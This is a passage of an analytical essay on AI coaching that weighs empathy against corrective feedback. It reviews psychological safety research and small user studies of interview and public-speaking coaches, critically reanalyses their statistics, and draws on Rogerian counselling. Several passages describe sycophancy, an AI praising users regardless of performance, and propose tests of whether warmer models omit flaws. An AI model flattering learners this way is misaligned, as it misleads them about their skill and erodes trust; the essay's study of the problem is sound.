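# Empathy and Corrective Feedback in AI Coaching: Psychological Safety, Skill-Building and Trust

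## What an AI coach does, and why support and criticism can conflict

An AI coach is a conversational system that helps a person practise a skill or pursue a goal over several turns, rather than doing the task for them. A student might use one to rehearse a job interview, or a manager might rehearse a difficult talk with an employee. Newer coaches run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, with instructions from the developer about how to behave. The coach in *GROW* (2026) helps university students explore their values and set goals, then checks in on their progress. *Beyond Chat* (2025) also counts Duolingo Max and Khanmigo as coaches because these educational products generate practice scenarios and role-plays. *Not My Truce* (2026) describes systems for rehearsing negotiations and workplace conflicts while little is at stake.

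People make mistakes when they practise a skill with a coach, and those who expect humiliation tend to hide their mistakes or stop trying, which is a reason to make the coach kind. But learners also need to hear what they did wrong, and that may not feel kind. People who build, choose or judge AI coaches need to know whether one system can support learners and correct them while keeping their trust.

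### Between counselling and tutoring

Professional coaches describe their work more loosely than "practice with feedback". The International Coaching Federation (ICF), a professional body that accredits coaches, defines coaching in its *Artificial Intelligence Coaching Framework and Standards* (2024) as "partnering with clients in a thought-provoking and creative process" that inspires them to reach their potential. *‘Getting better all the time’* (Passmore, Tee and Rutschmann, 2025) defines an AI coaching agent as a program that converses in natural language to strengthen the user's personal responsibility, self-awareness and "choicefulness". Neither definition mentions mistakes. Alpina, the coaching chatbot that Passmore and colleagues evaluated, follows a tradition in which the coach gives no advice. Its developers instructed it to be supportive and empathetic and to offer no advice or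 suggestions. This avoids the conflict between support and criticism by leaving out the criticism. Someone preparing for an interview probably wants more than that, and even the ICF standard asks for timely, specific feedback.

Counselling is one of the fields closest to coaching. *Referring a Client to Therapy* (Hullinger and DiGirolamo, 2018), a guide for coaches whose clients may need a therapist, distinguishes coaching from therapy by focus, purpose and population. Therapy often deals with emotions and the past, aims at healing, and tends to serve people with some level of dysfunction or disorder. Coaching deals with the present and future, aims at performance or learning, and assumes the client functions well. The guide compares the coach to an athletic trainer and the therapist to a doctor of sports medicine. Both know anatomy, but the trainer assumes the athlete is healthy and refers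 them to the doctor if there are signs of injury. In practice the boundary is unclear, and *a flourishing community*, an article from the British counselling association BACP, reports that long debates have not settled where it lies.

Coaching and counselling differ in how success is judged. A counselling session can succeed if the client leaves relieved, or with a better understanding of themselves. Interview practice has failed in its main purpose if the student leaves relieved but still answers as badly as before.

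Tutoring, by contrast, deals with problems that have known answers. An intelligent tutoring system holds a model of how an expert solves the problem, so it can compare the learner's steps with a correct path. *AI That Helps Us Help Each Other* (2025), a paper on coaching for entrepreneurs, says this works very well in algebra but argues that it fails where the goals and the criteria of success are unclear. In *Substance over Style*, Srinivas, Xu and colleagues (2025) make a similar point about health coaching, where the client's goals change during the conversation and there is no single correct answer. So a coach's criticism is often a judgement, such as whether an interview answer was persuasive, which the learner can dispute and the coach can get wrong. Some criticism is still factual, such as pointing out that the answer had no ending.

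Some coaching scholars reject the idea of AI coaching. Bachkirova and Kemp (2024), in *‘AI coaching’*, ask whether such systems offer a substitute that has the outward form of coaching but none of its foundations. As *Can AI Chatbots Provide Coaching in Engineering?* (2026) summarises their case, genuine coaching needs qualities such as joint inquiry, a relationship of trust and mutual accountability, and software cannot hold values or make commitments. This is partly a dispute over what the word "coaching" means. A student can get better at interviews with help from software that has made no commitment to anyone, just as people do with a mirror or a voice recorder. The objection is stronger when applied to support, because encouragement may be worth less from a speaker with nothing at stake.

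### One answer, three replies

A student who is anxious about a first round of job interviews might practise with an AI coach by answering "Tell me about a conflict you handled." The robot interview coach described in *Tackling the Scaffolding Paradox* (Zhang, He and Santos, 2026) has much the same question in its script, along with a reassurance that many people find it tough. In this example, the student talks for three minutes about a group project and a teammate who kept missing deadlines, and most of the answer is background. The student mentions taking the teammate aside to ask what was going on, which is the sort of thing an interviewer hopes to hear, but never says how the conflict ended.

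One possible reply contains only expressed empathy, meaning words that show a person's feelings were noticed and understood, whether or not the speaker feels anything:

> That sounds like a stressful few weeks, and it isn't easy to talk about a falling-out with someone you had to keep working with. Thank you for telling me. We can go on to the next question whenever you're ready.

The reply acknowledges the student and probably makes them more willing to carry on. Nothing in it is false, but it doesn't tell the student that the ending was missing, so they may well assume the work was acceptable.

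Another reply contains only corrective feedback, which is information about what in a performance fell short and how to improve it:

> The answer ran to three minutes and had no ending. Cut the background to two sentences. Finish with what happened to the project.

In about twenty words, this feedback gives the student everything they need to fix the answer. But it leaves out the talk with the teammate, which was the best part, so the student may cut that along with the rest. It also leaves out that a poor first attempt is normal. Many people would just try again, but an anxious student might take the feedback as a judgment of themselves.

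A reply can also do both:

> That's a stressful thing to describe, and plenty of people ramble when they're nervous. You were right to mention taking your teammate aside. But you stopped before saying how it ended, so an interviewer can't tell whether it worked. Could you try again in ninety seconds, and keep the last two sentences for the result?

This response has drawbacks, even though it seems clearly the best option. It is more than twice as long as the bare correction, and a nervous person has to take it all in. The student did not choose whether to hear criticism at that moment. The kind opening may also seem meant only to soften the criticism, in which case it will not comfort anybody for long.

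The ninety-second limit and the two reserved sentences are scaffolding, which is temporary help that lets a learner do what they cannot yet do alone. The coach withdraws it as the learner's skill grows, so by the fifth question the student should be leaving room for an ending without a reminder. A coach can overdo this kind of help, and *Beyond Chat* lists excessive correction among the things that can lower a learner's self-confidence.

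Warmth is broader than empathy. It is how friendly and well-meaning a speaker seems, and a patient tone or a joke can convey it, as can a remark about feelings. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, praise or validate the user when the facts do not warrant it. The purely empathic reply above is not sycophantic, because acknowledging that a story was stressful is not a claim about how well the student told it. Adding just four words, "Great answer, very clear", would make it sycophantic, which suggests that a coach might easily slide from empathy into sycophancy.

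### Psychological safety is not comfort

Psychological safety is the belief that one can make mistakes, ask questions or admit weakness without humiliation or punishment. *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (Edmondson, 1999), a study of 51 teams at an office-furniture manufacturer, gives the standard account and defines it as a shared belief that the team is safe for interpersonal risk taking. Someone who asks for help, admits an error or seeks feedback may look incompetent, so people often keep quiet even when speaking up would help everyone. In Edmondson's earlier research at a hospital, one nurse said that you were never afraid to tell the nurse manager about a drug error, while a nurse on another team said, "You get put on trial!"

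By this definition, a safe team can be demanding. Edmondson writes that the term suggests "neither a careless sense of permissiveness, nor an unrelentingly positive affect", and her clearest example involves criticism. The factory's Stain Team passed its parts on to other workers, who sometimes reported drips on an edge. One member, Margie, recalled that the team used to respond by looking for something the other person had done wrong. Now she thanked them and fixed the drips. The complaints were the same, but she explained that she now saw them as coming from people who wanted a good product and weren't trying to put the team down.

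Edmondson's surveys are consistent with this. Teams that reported more safety also reported more learning behaviour, such as seeking feedback and discussing errors, and outside observers also rated those teams higher on learning. A survey taken at one time cannot show whether safety or learning came first, and Edmondson notes that her data could not cleanly separate safety from related ideas, especially trust.

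People still confuse psychological safety with being nice. On her website, in *Psychological Safety Does Not Equal "Anything Goes"*, Edmondson complains that people take safety to mean lower standards, when its purpose is to let them have difficult conversations. In *What People Get Wrong About Psychological Safety*, Edmondson and Kerrissey (2025) describe two common misreadings, that safety means being nice and that it must reduce performance. They also warn, as quoted by the Harvard Chan School, that practising it "may not be comfortable".

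Psychological safety should be applied to AI coaching with care, because Edmondson studied groups of colleagues, who can blame each other and damage each other's prospects. A student alone with software faces less of that, unless a teacher or an employer can read the transcript, but still faces embarrassment and the dread of finding out that they are bad at something. Extending the concept to a student is plausible, since Edmondson traces it to work from 1965 about what individuals need in order to feel secure enough to change. For the student, safety would mean being willing to give a bad answer, hear what was bad about it and try again. A purely empathic reply doesn't test that willingness, because it gives the student nothing hard to hear.

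Trust is different from psychological safety. Edmondson describes it as the expectation that another's future actions will favour one's interests, so that one is willing to be vulnerable to them. The student could feel safe with the coach because nobody is watching, yet not trust its advice. Students can also trust an excellent teacher who frightens them. Trust is useful when it is calibrated, rising and falling with the coach's actual reliability, so more trust is not always better.

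### Three claims inside the trade-off

In principle, support and criticism need not conflict. Srinivas and colleagues interviewed 11 health coaches and sorted their advice into substance, such as relevant recommendations, and style, such as active listening, and a reply can have plenty of both. The case for a trade-off combines three claims: that support alone does not teach, that criticism reduces safety and trust, and that making a coach warm makes it less honest.

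Any of these could be true while the others are false, and each calls for a different response. If the only problem is that support does not teach, a designer can solve it by adding corrections to a warm coach. If criticism reduces trust, wording and timing matter a great deal, and some trust may be lost even when both are good. If warmth makes a coach less honest, a coach told to be both kind and candid may never mention the missing ending, and the designer may not notice because the students will seem happy.

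Testing whether support alone teaches means measuring skill gain, which is improvement in performance as scored by someone or something other than the learner. The natural test is to let some students practise with a purely empathic coach and others with one that adds corrections, then ask recruiters to score a fresh answer from each student without knowing which coach the student had. A group that practises without feedback would also help, since repetition alone probably improves answers. Learners' own ratings cannot answer this question. Passmore and colleagues describe a scheme from training research with four levels of evaluation: learners' satisfaction, what they learned, how their behaviour changed and what difference it made to their work. Satisfaction is the easiest to collect and the least informative about skill. Zhang and colleagues note that their work on the robot coach still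 lacks blind scoring by recruiters.

To find out whether criticism reduces safety and trust, researchers would have to vary the criticism and keep the rest of the coaching the same. They could then ask learners questions like those in Edmondson's survey, which included whether the team often holds a mistake against the person who made it. Learners' behaviour may reveal more than their answers, for example whether they come back the next day, pick a harder question or admit to not having an example. Researchers would need to measure safety and trust separately, because criticism might lower one and raise the other. A student stung by a correction may also conclude that this coach's praise means something. They would also have to keep measuring for a while, since a drop straight after a harsh remark could be gone within a week. *Not My Truce* points out that research on AI coaching has mostly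 examined whether it works on average, which leaves open whether the same criticism helps one kind of person and puts off another.

The claim about warmth and honesty concerns the model, so researchers can test it without learners. They can make a warmer version of a language model, through further training or instructions, and give both versions the same material containing known flaws. Then they count how often each version fails to mention a flaw or agrees with something false. Any retraining might damage the model, so if they retrain it, they also need a version retrained in the same way towards a neutral or cold manner. Some of the test messages should sound like the anxious student, because a model that becomes agreeable only when the user sounds upset would do fine on calm factual questions.

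## What small user studies found

Several research groups have built AI coaches and watched people practise with them, usually a few dozen people and sometimes fewer than ten. The robot interview coach from Zhang and colleagues most closely matches the choice between the three replies above. The researchers began with a purely empathic coach, then added criticism, and then let students decide whether to hear it. *Bridging Psychological Safety and Skill Guidance* (Zhang, He and Santos, 2026), a shorter account of the same sessions, differs in some details.

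### An empathic robot and a neutral one

The researchers recruited nine students at the University of Tennessee who reported moderate to high interview anxiety and expected to face important interviews soon. One dropped out after the first session, leaving six women and two men aged 18 to 27. They each attended three sessions of about an hour in a soundproofed laboratory and answered eight to ten interview questions each time. They sat a metre from Misty II, a programmable robot that can change its facial expression and move its head and arms. OpenAI's gpt-realtime speech model generated the robot's speech. Researchers watched from behind a one-way mirror, and the students knew that someone could step in.

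In Phase I, each student met two versions of the robot. The neutral version acknowledged an answer with something like "Understood" and moved on. The empathic version drew on person-centred therapy, Carl Rogers's form of counselling based on empathic understanding, genuineness and unconditional positive regard (accepting the client whatever they say or feel). It was instructed to reflect the student's feelings, present the session as free of pressure and grading, and nod and gesture.

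Students rated the empathic robot 6.06 out of 7 for warmth and the neutral one 2.06. They also filled in a 12-item questionnaire about their relationship with the robot, adapted from one that clients use to rate therapists. On its scale from −3 to +3, the empathic robot averaged 1.56 and the neutral one −0.94. Competence ratings did not differ significantly (p = .340).

The very large gap in warmth mostly confirms that the robots followed their instructions. The warmth score averages just two adjectives, "compassionate" and "sociable", and the researchers had told one robot to be compassionate and the other to collect data neutrally. The neutral robot also had no instructions to gesture, so some of the difference may have come from nods and arm movements, which a coach in a chat window doesn't have.

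In interviews after the session, one student said of the empathic robot, "I didn't feel like I had to create a perfect answer", which is close to psychological safety in Edmondson's sense. Another enjoyed hearing "great job" but knew that a real interviewer would probably never say it. Several students wanted more than encouragement. One (P5) complained of getting only positives and asked to hear what to improve, saying "it hurts me, but it helps me improve." Another (P4) wanted "a little bit of criticism", and a third (P1) worried about people going into a real interview confident in answers that weren't relevant.

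Students felt supported but under-coached, which Zhang and colleagues call the safety-guidance gap. This is probably unsurprising among people who sign up for interview coaching. But at least some of these students asked to be told what they did wrong, which a designer might not have expected from anxious students.

### Feedback after every answer, or at the end

In Phase II, the researchers kept the robot's empathic manner and added feedback in two modes. In Rehearsal mode, the robot followed each answer with a brief reflection of the student's feelings, then strengths, points to improve and suggestions for practice. In Mock Interview mode, it gave only the reflection after each answer and saved its feedback for a summary at the end.

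Students found the feedback's content helpful and professional, but both modes annoyed them. In Rehearsal mode, P5 was still thinking about how to improve one answer when the next question came. P3 couldn't remember all the advice and asked for only a couple of points. P7 reported spending more time listening to the robot than talking. Mock Interview mode kept the conversation flowing, but P5 found the closing summary too general to show what to fix in each answer.

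Zhang and colleagues call this the scaffolding paradox, because guidance made things clearer but also got in the way. I think some of this came from how they built the two modes.

In Rehearsal mode, the researchers instructed the robot to move to the next question right after giving feedback, without waiting for a response. Anyone who hears three kinds of comment on one answer and must immediately start another is likely to feel overloaded. After the first session, P5 had suggested going over the question again after some feedback, which this mode didn't allow. The closing summary was vague partly because the researchers had planned it as a list of generic strengths and optional areas for growth. Participants might have complained less about a robot that gave one correction and a second try, or a summary that went through the answers one by one.

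Some students also began to find the robot's kindness irritating. P4 suspected that it "has to say something nice". P5 said that constant positive feedback "makes me question whether it's just the program saying that", rather than a sign of having done well. P7 found the robot a little too encouraging. These students objected mainly to the praise, and less to having their feelings acknowledged. If every answer earns praise, students can't use it to judge which answers were good.

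It is unclear how students ended up in each mode. According to the long paper, each student chose a mode at the start and kept it for the rest of the session. The short paper calls the phase a between-subjects comparison, which normally means that researchers assign different people to different conditions. But P5 commented on both modes. If students chose for themselves, those who wanted a realistic interview probably picked Mock Interview, so any difference between the modes could reflect who picked them.

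### Letting students decline the criticism

In Phase III, the robot asked after most answers, "Would you like professional feedback on this answer?" Students who said yes heard a short reflection and concise feedback on what worked, what to improve and how to practise, while the others went straight to the next question. The researchers also cut the empathy to one sentence per answer, although the instructions printed in the long paper allow one or two. At the start, the robot explained how many questions to expect and how long they would take, because students had asked for this.

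Students liked choosing whether to receive feedback. P4 was glad to say no "when I just wanted to move on", and P8 said that optional feedback didn't feel like a constraint. On scales from 0 to 100, the eight students rated the final robot an average of 91 for useful information and 93 for help with managing stress, but only 65 for natural behaviour. Some showed mild fatigue at answering the same yes-or-no question repeatedly, and P8 wanted a robot "smart enough to know when to step in".

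The researchers logged whether students accepted each offer of feedback but do not report how often they did. The acceptance rate is important for interpreting students' good opinion of the robot. If they accepted nearly every time, they still thought well of the robot after a fair amount of criticism. If they mostly declined, they spent much of the session talking to a briefer version of the empathic robot from Phase I, so it is unsurprising that they still found it warm.

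Students' anxiety about interviews fell over the three sessions, at least on one measure, a standard questionnaire with answers from 1 to 5 that they completed before the first session and after the last. Social anxiety, such as worrying about the impression one makes, fell from 3.35 to 2.65 (p < .001). Communication anxiety, such as being unable to express one's thoughts, fell from 3.02 to 2.56 (p = .045). Physical signs such as trembling hands barely changed (p = .685).

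The fall in communication anxiety (p = .045) is not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Running three tests raises the chance of a false positive, so the Bonferroni correction divides the usual threshold of .05 by three, to about .017. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in the long paper that the result misses this threshold, but in the short one they call the fall significant and mention no correction.

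Social anxiety clearly fell, but the study can't establish why. Every student practised with a robot, so nobody knows how much anxiety would have fallen without one. The researchers selected people who were anxious at the time, and people selected at a high point tend to drift back towards their usual level. Three hours of answering interview questions might also calm someone, regardless of who asks them. Even if the robot caused the fall, the measurements span all three phases, so they can't isolate the effect of optional feedback.

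### Did the bond survive the criticism?

Zhang and colleagues checked whether criticism had damaged the relationship by comparing ratings of the purely empathic robot in Phase I with ratings of the final robot. They found no significant difference in warmth (p = .425) or relationship quality (p = .073), and concluded that the bond was intact. Eight participants are too few to support this conclusion, which is the study's most important claim for anyone designing a coach.

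A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were really no difference. A high value may mean that nothing changed, or that the study was too small to detect the change. The usual test for people measured twice is a paired t-test, which compares the average change with how much the changes vary from person to person. With eight people, it has an 80% chance of detecting a real change only if the change is at least about 1.16 standard deviations, which is very large. If criticism had lowered people's goodwill toward the robot by half a standard deviation, a study this size would have missed it about three times out of four. Detecting that drop with 80% probability takes about 34 people.

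The result for relationship quality is also not very reassuring. If p = .073 came from a paired t-test, the test statistic was about 2.11. Dividing it by the square root of eight gives a loss of about 0.75 standard deviations, which most researchers would call substantial. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 1.6 standard deviations to a gain of about 0.1, so the students' ratings are compatible with anything from no loss to a serious one. For warmth, the same calculation gives a change of about 0.30 standard deviations, with a similarly wide interval.

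The results in the long paper suggest that the change was a loss. The researchers used Dunnett's test, which compares several conditions with one control, to compare the empathic robot in each phase with the neutral robot from Phase I. All the differences were significant, and they took this as evidence that warmth and the relationship had held up. But the test statistics shrink from phase to phase. When the groups are the same size, the test divides every difference by the same amount, so readers can calculate the average ratings in the later phases from the statistics.

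| Robot | Warmth (1 to 7) | Test statistic | Relationship (−3 to +3) | Test statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, Phase I | 2.06 | | −0.94 | |
| Empathic, Phase I | 6.06 | 8.34 | 1.56 | 5.00 |
| With feedback, Phase II | about 5.9 | 7.95 | about 1.4 | 4.67 |
| With optional feedback, Phase III | about 5.7 | 7.56 | about 1.2 | 4.27 |

By Phase III the robot had lost about 15% of its original lead over the neutral robot on relationship quality, and about 9% on warmth. These declines are modest, and students still rated the final robot far above the neutral one. But the neutral robot, which says "Understood" and moves on, is a very weak comparison. A coach could lose much of its students' goodwill and still be rated higher.

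Criticism may not have caused the decline. The researchers also shortened the robot's expressions of empathy, and a talking robot is less novel by the third visit. Because every participant experienced these changes in the same order, the study can't separate these explanations.

The researchers report in the short paper's abstract that the empathic robot established psychological safety with an effect size of 3.27 standard deviations, but none of their questionnaires measures psychological safety. The figure matches the result for warmth, where the test statistic of 9.24 divided by the square root of eight is 3.27. It therefore reflects how compassionate and sociable the robot seemed to the students, and is little evidence of whether they felt able to give a bad answer in front of it.

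The two papers differ in smaller ways too. The effect size for the relationship in Phase I is 2.96 in the short paper and 2.73 in the long one, and the starting score for social anxiety is 3.31 in one and 3.35 in the other. The short paper gives the study's length as two weeks, while the long paper gives three weeks in its methods and two in its limitations. These differences don't change the overall findings, but they are a reason not to rely on the exact figures.

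Without blind scoring, the study cannot show whether the students got better at interviews. It is most useful as a record of what annoyed eight anxious participants and what they asked for instead.

### Style without substance

Srinivas and colleagues built five text-based health coaches on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and had 31 people talk to each one in random order, for a total of 155 conversations. Each person picked a problem that mattered to them, such as sleep or fitness, opened every conversation with the same sentence and ranked the coaches at the end.

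The directive coach offered advice straight away, as ordinary chatbots tend to. The interrogative coaches asked many questions before recommending anything. The facilitative coaches asked fewer questions, made suggestions sooner and checked what the user thought of them. The interrogative and facilitative coaches each came in a base version and an expert version. The expert versions' instructions drew on the researchers' interviews with human health coaches and put more weight on motivation and encouragement.

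The table gives the percentage of users who ranked each coach first or second. The substance and style columns each average several rankings, such as relevant recommendations for substance and tone for style.

| Coach | Overall | Substance | Style | Empathy alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert facilitative | 61 | 66 | 44 | 61 |
| Base facilitative | 58 | 52 | 57 | 61 |
| Directive | 42 | 44 | 45 | 35 |
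| Base interrogative | 35 | 32 | 39 | 26 |
| Expert interrogative | 3 | 7 | 14 | 16 |

Only one of 31 people ranked the expert interrogative coach in their top two. (One passage of the paper swaps its overall figure with that of the base interrogative coach, but the ranking counts show which figure belongs to which coach.) The coach's instructions stressed motivation, yet users complained that it asked endless questions and gave them little in return. Srinivas and colleagues conclude that people dislike an encouraging style without substance.

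That conclusion is plausible, but this coach is a poor example of it because users also ranked it last for empathy and encouragement. They did not see it as warm but lacking in substance. Perhaps its encouragement sounded hollow, or irritation at all its questions lowered every rating. The two facilitative coaches make a better comparison. The base version did better on style and the expert version on substance. Thirteen people ranked the expert version first and eight the base version, but the two were nearly tied once second places were included. One user found the base version less "warm and welcoming" but appreciated its directness.

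Among the qualities rated, a realistic and engaging personality was the strongest predictor of overall satisfaction, just ahead of handling the user's feedback well. Helping users explore the motivation behind their goals was associated with lower satisfaction, possibly because the unpopular interrogative coach did so much of it.

The study provides less evidence about criticism. The coaches recommended changes to people's habits, but nobody performed a skill in front of them and heard what was wrong with it. People wanted something they could use, which is evidence against a coach that is only supportive. The results don't show whether people would have welcomed blunt criticism of their own performance as much as advice about bedtime.

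Srinivas and colleagues also had three human health coaches and a newer Gemini model rate the transcripts. On questions about the working alliance (the bond between client and helper, and their agreement on goals and tasks), the human coaches' ratings agreed fairly well with the users' (a correlation of 0.48), but the model's hardly did (0.16). A developer who uses a language model to judge whether a coach seems supportive may therefore get a different answer than users would give.

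### Other learners who wanted criticism

Complaints about praise also came up in a study of interview practice. *Designing Conversational AI to Support Think-Aloud Practice in Technical Interview Preparation* (Daryanto, Stil and colleagues, 2025) describes 17 computer science students rehearsing interviews in which candidates explain their thinking while writing code. Six of them objected that the AI interviewer responded positively however good or bad their explanation was, even though the tool gave criticism on a separate screen afterwards. They wanted the option of a stricter interviewer, partly because real ones can be harsh. Students found the step-by-step breakdown in the later feedback useful.

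People could also react differently to the same criticism. Two women in the study tended to say "sorry" while they worked, and the tool told both that they sounded unsure. One, who was not a native English speaker, felt that the tool had misread her and should leave "room for error". The other thought it was "really cool to see as feedback". She had also said that she preferred practising with AI to looking vulnerable in front of friends, so she felt safe partly because no one else was there.

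That kind of safety may be fragile. In *Learner-Centered Design of Educational Tools for Cross-Expertise Technical Communication in Computing Contexts* (2026), one participant said that continual feedback would create the "feeling that someone is watching me do it" and change how they communicated. A coach that comments on everything could make learners feel watched again, which they were trying to avoid.

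Only one of these small studies compared feedback with no feedback and scored what people did. In *FaciliTrain*, Jiang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a voice-based system for practising leading a group discussion. Twelve people learned five techniques, such as inviting quieter members to speak and connecting what people had said. Six received AI feedback after each attempt, and the other six reflected on their own. All twelve then led a new simulated discussion about immigration, and two researchers coded their responses for use of the techniques.

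The groups scored almost the same for accuracy, 0.63 with feedback and 0.64 without, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Comfort fell by 0.67 points among people who received feedback and rose by 0.33 among those who didn't, a significant difference (p = .018). On its face, this is the worst result for corrective feedback in any of these studies, since the feedback made people less comfortable and no more skilled.

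The groups' different starting points make that reading doubtful. The feedback group's comfort score fell from 4.33 to about 3.7, while the other group's rose from 3.00 to about 3.3, so the feedback group was still slightly more comfortable at the end. Groups that start far apart by chance often move closer together when measured again. The feedback group also included two people with intermediate experience, while the other group had none. Jiang and colleagues warn that similar scores from six people per group are not evidence that feedback makes no difference.

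After the session, the researchers showed everyone the other group's version. Participants overwhelmingly preferred the one with AI feedback, including those who had practised without it. One participant said, "I need feedback, otherwise what is the meaning of practice?" If the loss of comfort was real, it did not stop them wanting feedback, which fits Edmondson's point that a safe setting can be uncomfortable.

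### What happened with larger groups

*Co-Design and User Evaluation of a Robotic Mental Well-Being Coach* (Rasouli, Ghafurian and Dautenhahn, 2025) tested a robot that helps students manage anxiety about public speaking. Fifty students gave it a high usability score of 84, and their mood improved after the session. There was no comparison group, so the larger number of participants does not help much. The robot was also designed to support well-being, so an improved mood is weak evidence about a coach that has to point out mistakes.

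Forghani, Rasouli and colleagues (2025) had Pepper, a humanoid robot, give people feedback on their public speaking. Fifty participants, nearly all of them students, gave a talk of two to three minutes on the history of Canada Day while Pepper listened and nodded. The robot then commented on matters such as pace, filler words and eye contact, placing its criticism between positive remarks. Participants reported little anxiety towards the robot (1.74 out of 5) and high trust in it (4.21 out of 5). So people can hear criticism from a machine and still trust it, at least after one short session with a polite robot.

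People with more anxiety about public speaking trusted the robot's feedback less and found it less useful, although they are the people a gentle coach is supposed to help. The correlation was modest and the researchers tested many others, so it may not replicate. Participants also trusted the feedback somewhat more than it deserved. A professional public speaking coach watched nine of the sessions and rated the feedback highly overall, but disagreed with some of the robot's judgments about eye contact and vocal variety. In one session, the professional found the speech "quite monotonic" and disputed the robot's assessment of its pitch.

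The best evidence that specific feedback need not make people more anxious is a randomised study of 120 people. In *Designing and evaluating LLM-driven coaching agents for VR public speaking practice*, Chang, Che and Zhang (2026) had participants give two speeches to three virtual judges in a virtual classroom. Half received coaching based on their own speech, and half received generic feedback with a similar amount of attention. The tailored coaching began by acknowledging nerves and naming a strength, then suggested one or two small changes and a short drill to try before the next speech. People who received it reported larger falls in anxiety, and their anxiety was still lower when they spoke in the same virtual room a week and a month later.

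The comparison with the generic group makes it harder to attribute the whole difference to practice or attention. But the tailored coaching also included calming exercises, such as taking a slow breath, so the benefit might not have come from the corrections. Chang and colleagues did not have independent judges rate the speeches, so we don't know whether the calmer speakers also spoke better.

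## How much empathy to build in: lessons from counselling and coaching

Counsellors have argued since at least the 1940s about how much to tell their clients, and researchers have tested some of their answers. Zhang and colleagues drew on this tradition when they gave their interview robot a person-centred manner. The praise that irritated their students did not come from that tradition, since Rogers, an American psychologist, wanted counsellors to avoid praise as well as blame.

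### What Rogers asked of a counsellor

In *The Necessary and Sufficient Conditions of Therapeutic Personality Change* (1957), Rogers listed six conditions. The client and therapist are in psychological contact. The client is anxious or vulnerable because their self-image doesn't match their experience. The therapist is genuine in the relationship, feels unconditional positive regard for the client, and understands how things look from the client's side. Finally, the client notices this regard and understanding, at least a little. Rogers claimed that if these conditions last for some time, the client will change, and that nothing else is needed.

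A therapist who is bored but puts on a caring voice fails the condition of genuineness, however well they choose their words. Rogers (1946) had already warned in *Significant Aspects of Client-Centered Therapy*, a talk to hospital staff, that the method "cannot be a trick or a tool". He quoted a young minister in training who had set out to accept and reflect the client "if it kills you", but whose responses stayed wooden until he began to examine his own attitude to people.

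In the same talk, Rogers said that acceptance involves "neither approval nor disapproval", and he told counsellors not to advise, persuade or reassure. By this standard, a coach that says "great job" after every answer breaks the method, both because the remark is a judgement and because it isn't genuine if the coach would have made it whatever the student said.

Corrective feedback is a judgement too, so a strictly Rogerian interview coach could never mention the missing ending. When the minister's clients asked him for the next step, he similarly wondered whether it was right to leave a person helpless "when you might show him the way out". Rogers answered that clients can find the way themselves. That is plausible for someone deciding whether to leave a job, since much of what they need to know concerns their own wishes. It is much less plausible for interview practice, because a student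 who has never interviewed anyone can't work out what interviewers listen for by exploring their own feelings.

A coach can still use Rogers's distinction between feelings and conduct. Rogers said that a child in therapy may not break a window but is free to feel like breaking it. Similarly, a coach can accept that a student is nervous, or annoyed by the question, without accepting that the answer was good.

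It is harder to say whether software can be genuine. Software can express empathy in words, but Rogers required the therapist to experience both empathy and regard. If he was right that the experience is necessary, an AI coach probably can't provide person-centred therapy. But his last condition is that the client notices the therapist's empathy and regard, and perhaps noticing them accounts for most of the benefit. Designers can't settle the question, but they can stop a coach from inventing a past ("I remember my own first interview") and make its praise depend on the user's answer.

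### How a reflection works, turn by turn

Most people associate Rogers with reflection, a technique in which the counsellor puts the client's meaning or feeling into words and offers it back. But Rogers wrote in 1957 that therapy could do without it, because a technique mattered only as a way of fulfilling the six conditions.

*Empathic reflections by themselves are not effective* (Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, 2023) reviews studies that track reflections through recorded sessions in detail, including the length of pauses. In a typical exchange, the client describes some trouble and shows how they feel about it. The therapist then offers an understanding of it, often as a summary, and the client confirms or rejects it.

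In one example from Elliott and colleagues, a client called Paula has started standing up for herself and worries about going too far. Her therapist sums this up as looking for a healthy balance, in which she takes control without putting everyone off. Paula agrees before the therapist has finished, and the two nod together. In an earlier session, the therapist had guessed at the self-criticism behind Paula's feelings of failure and got it wrong. Paula said nothing, sighed heavily, waited almost nine more seconds and then said "no". Elliott and colleagues think a therapist with the right training would have recognised the silence and the sigh as disagreement.

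An AI coach can easily perform the therapist's step and neglect the client's. A text chat doesn't transmit sighs, and a voice system may treat a long pause as the end of the student's turn. The robot's Rehearsal mode moved to the next question straight after its feedback, so students had no chance to say that it had misread them.

The client's reply to a reflection can also help the coach choose which correction to give. Suppose the student with the unfinished story says, "I always lose it towards the end." The coach might answer, "So your mind goes blank when you get to the result?" If the student says yes, a fixed closing sentence to fall back on may help. If the student says, "No, I just never know how much to tell them," nerves aren't the problem and the coach should explain what an interviewer needs to hear.

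### Empathy predicts results, but reflections don't

Clients of therapists rated as more empathic tend to do better. In *Therapist empathy and client outcome*, Elliott, Bohart and colleagues (2018) combined 82 samples totalling 6,138 clients and found an average correlation of 0.28, which means that about 8% of the variation in clients' results is associated with differences in empathy. This is a fairly strong link for psychotherapy research, although it varied considerably between studies.

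In the 2023 review, Elliott and colleagues found almost no link between how often therapists used reflections and how well things went, whether measured in the client's next remark, at the end of the session or after the whole course of therapy. Across 43 samples totalling 2,710 clients, the average correlation was 0.02. Elaborate reflections did no better than simple ones. Correlations were slightly higher for summaries (0.15) and reflections of a client's wish to change (0.12), but neither was statistically significant. The correlations may be low partly because the researchers entered a zero whenever a study reported only that a result was not significant.

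The two findings are compatible because one concerns how well therapists understood their clients and the other how often they used reflections. Counting reflections doesn't distinguish Paula's good session from her bad one. A system prompt that tells an AI coach to begin every reply by reflecting the user's feelings also controls only how often the coach reflects, so there is little reason to expect it to help much.

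But the 0.28 may also overstate the effect of empathy. Clients who are getting better may rate their therapist more generously, and easy-going clients may both improve faster and bring out more warmth in the therapist. In the 2018 analysis, people's impressions of the therapist's empathy predicted results better than tests of how accurately the therapist had read the client. Feeling understood may matter more than being read correctly, or those impressions may partly reflect general satisfaction.

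Patients' own ratings of empathy predicted therapy success better than ratings by therapists or observers in two meta-analyses cited in *Perceived Psychotherapist's Empathy and Therapy Motivation as Determinants of Long-Term Therapy Success*, a study of hospital inpatients. Developers who want to know whether a coach seems understanding should therefore ask its users. Srinivas and colleagues found that a language model was a poor substitute for users' judgments.

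### Advice that doesn't start an argument

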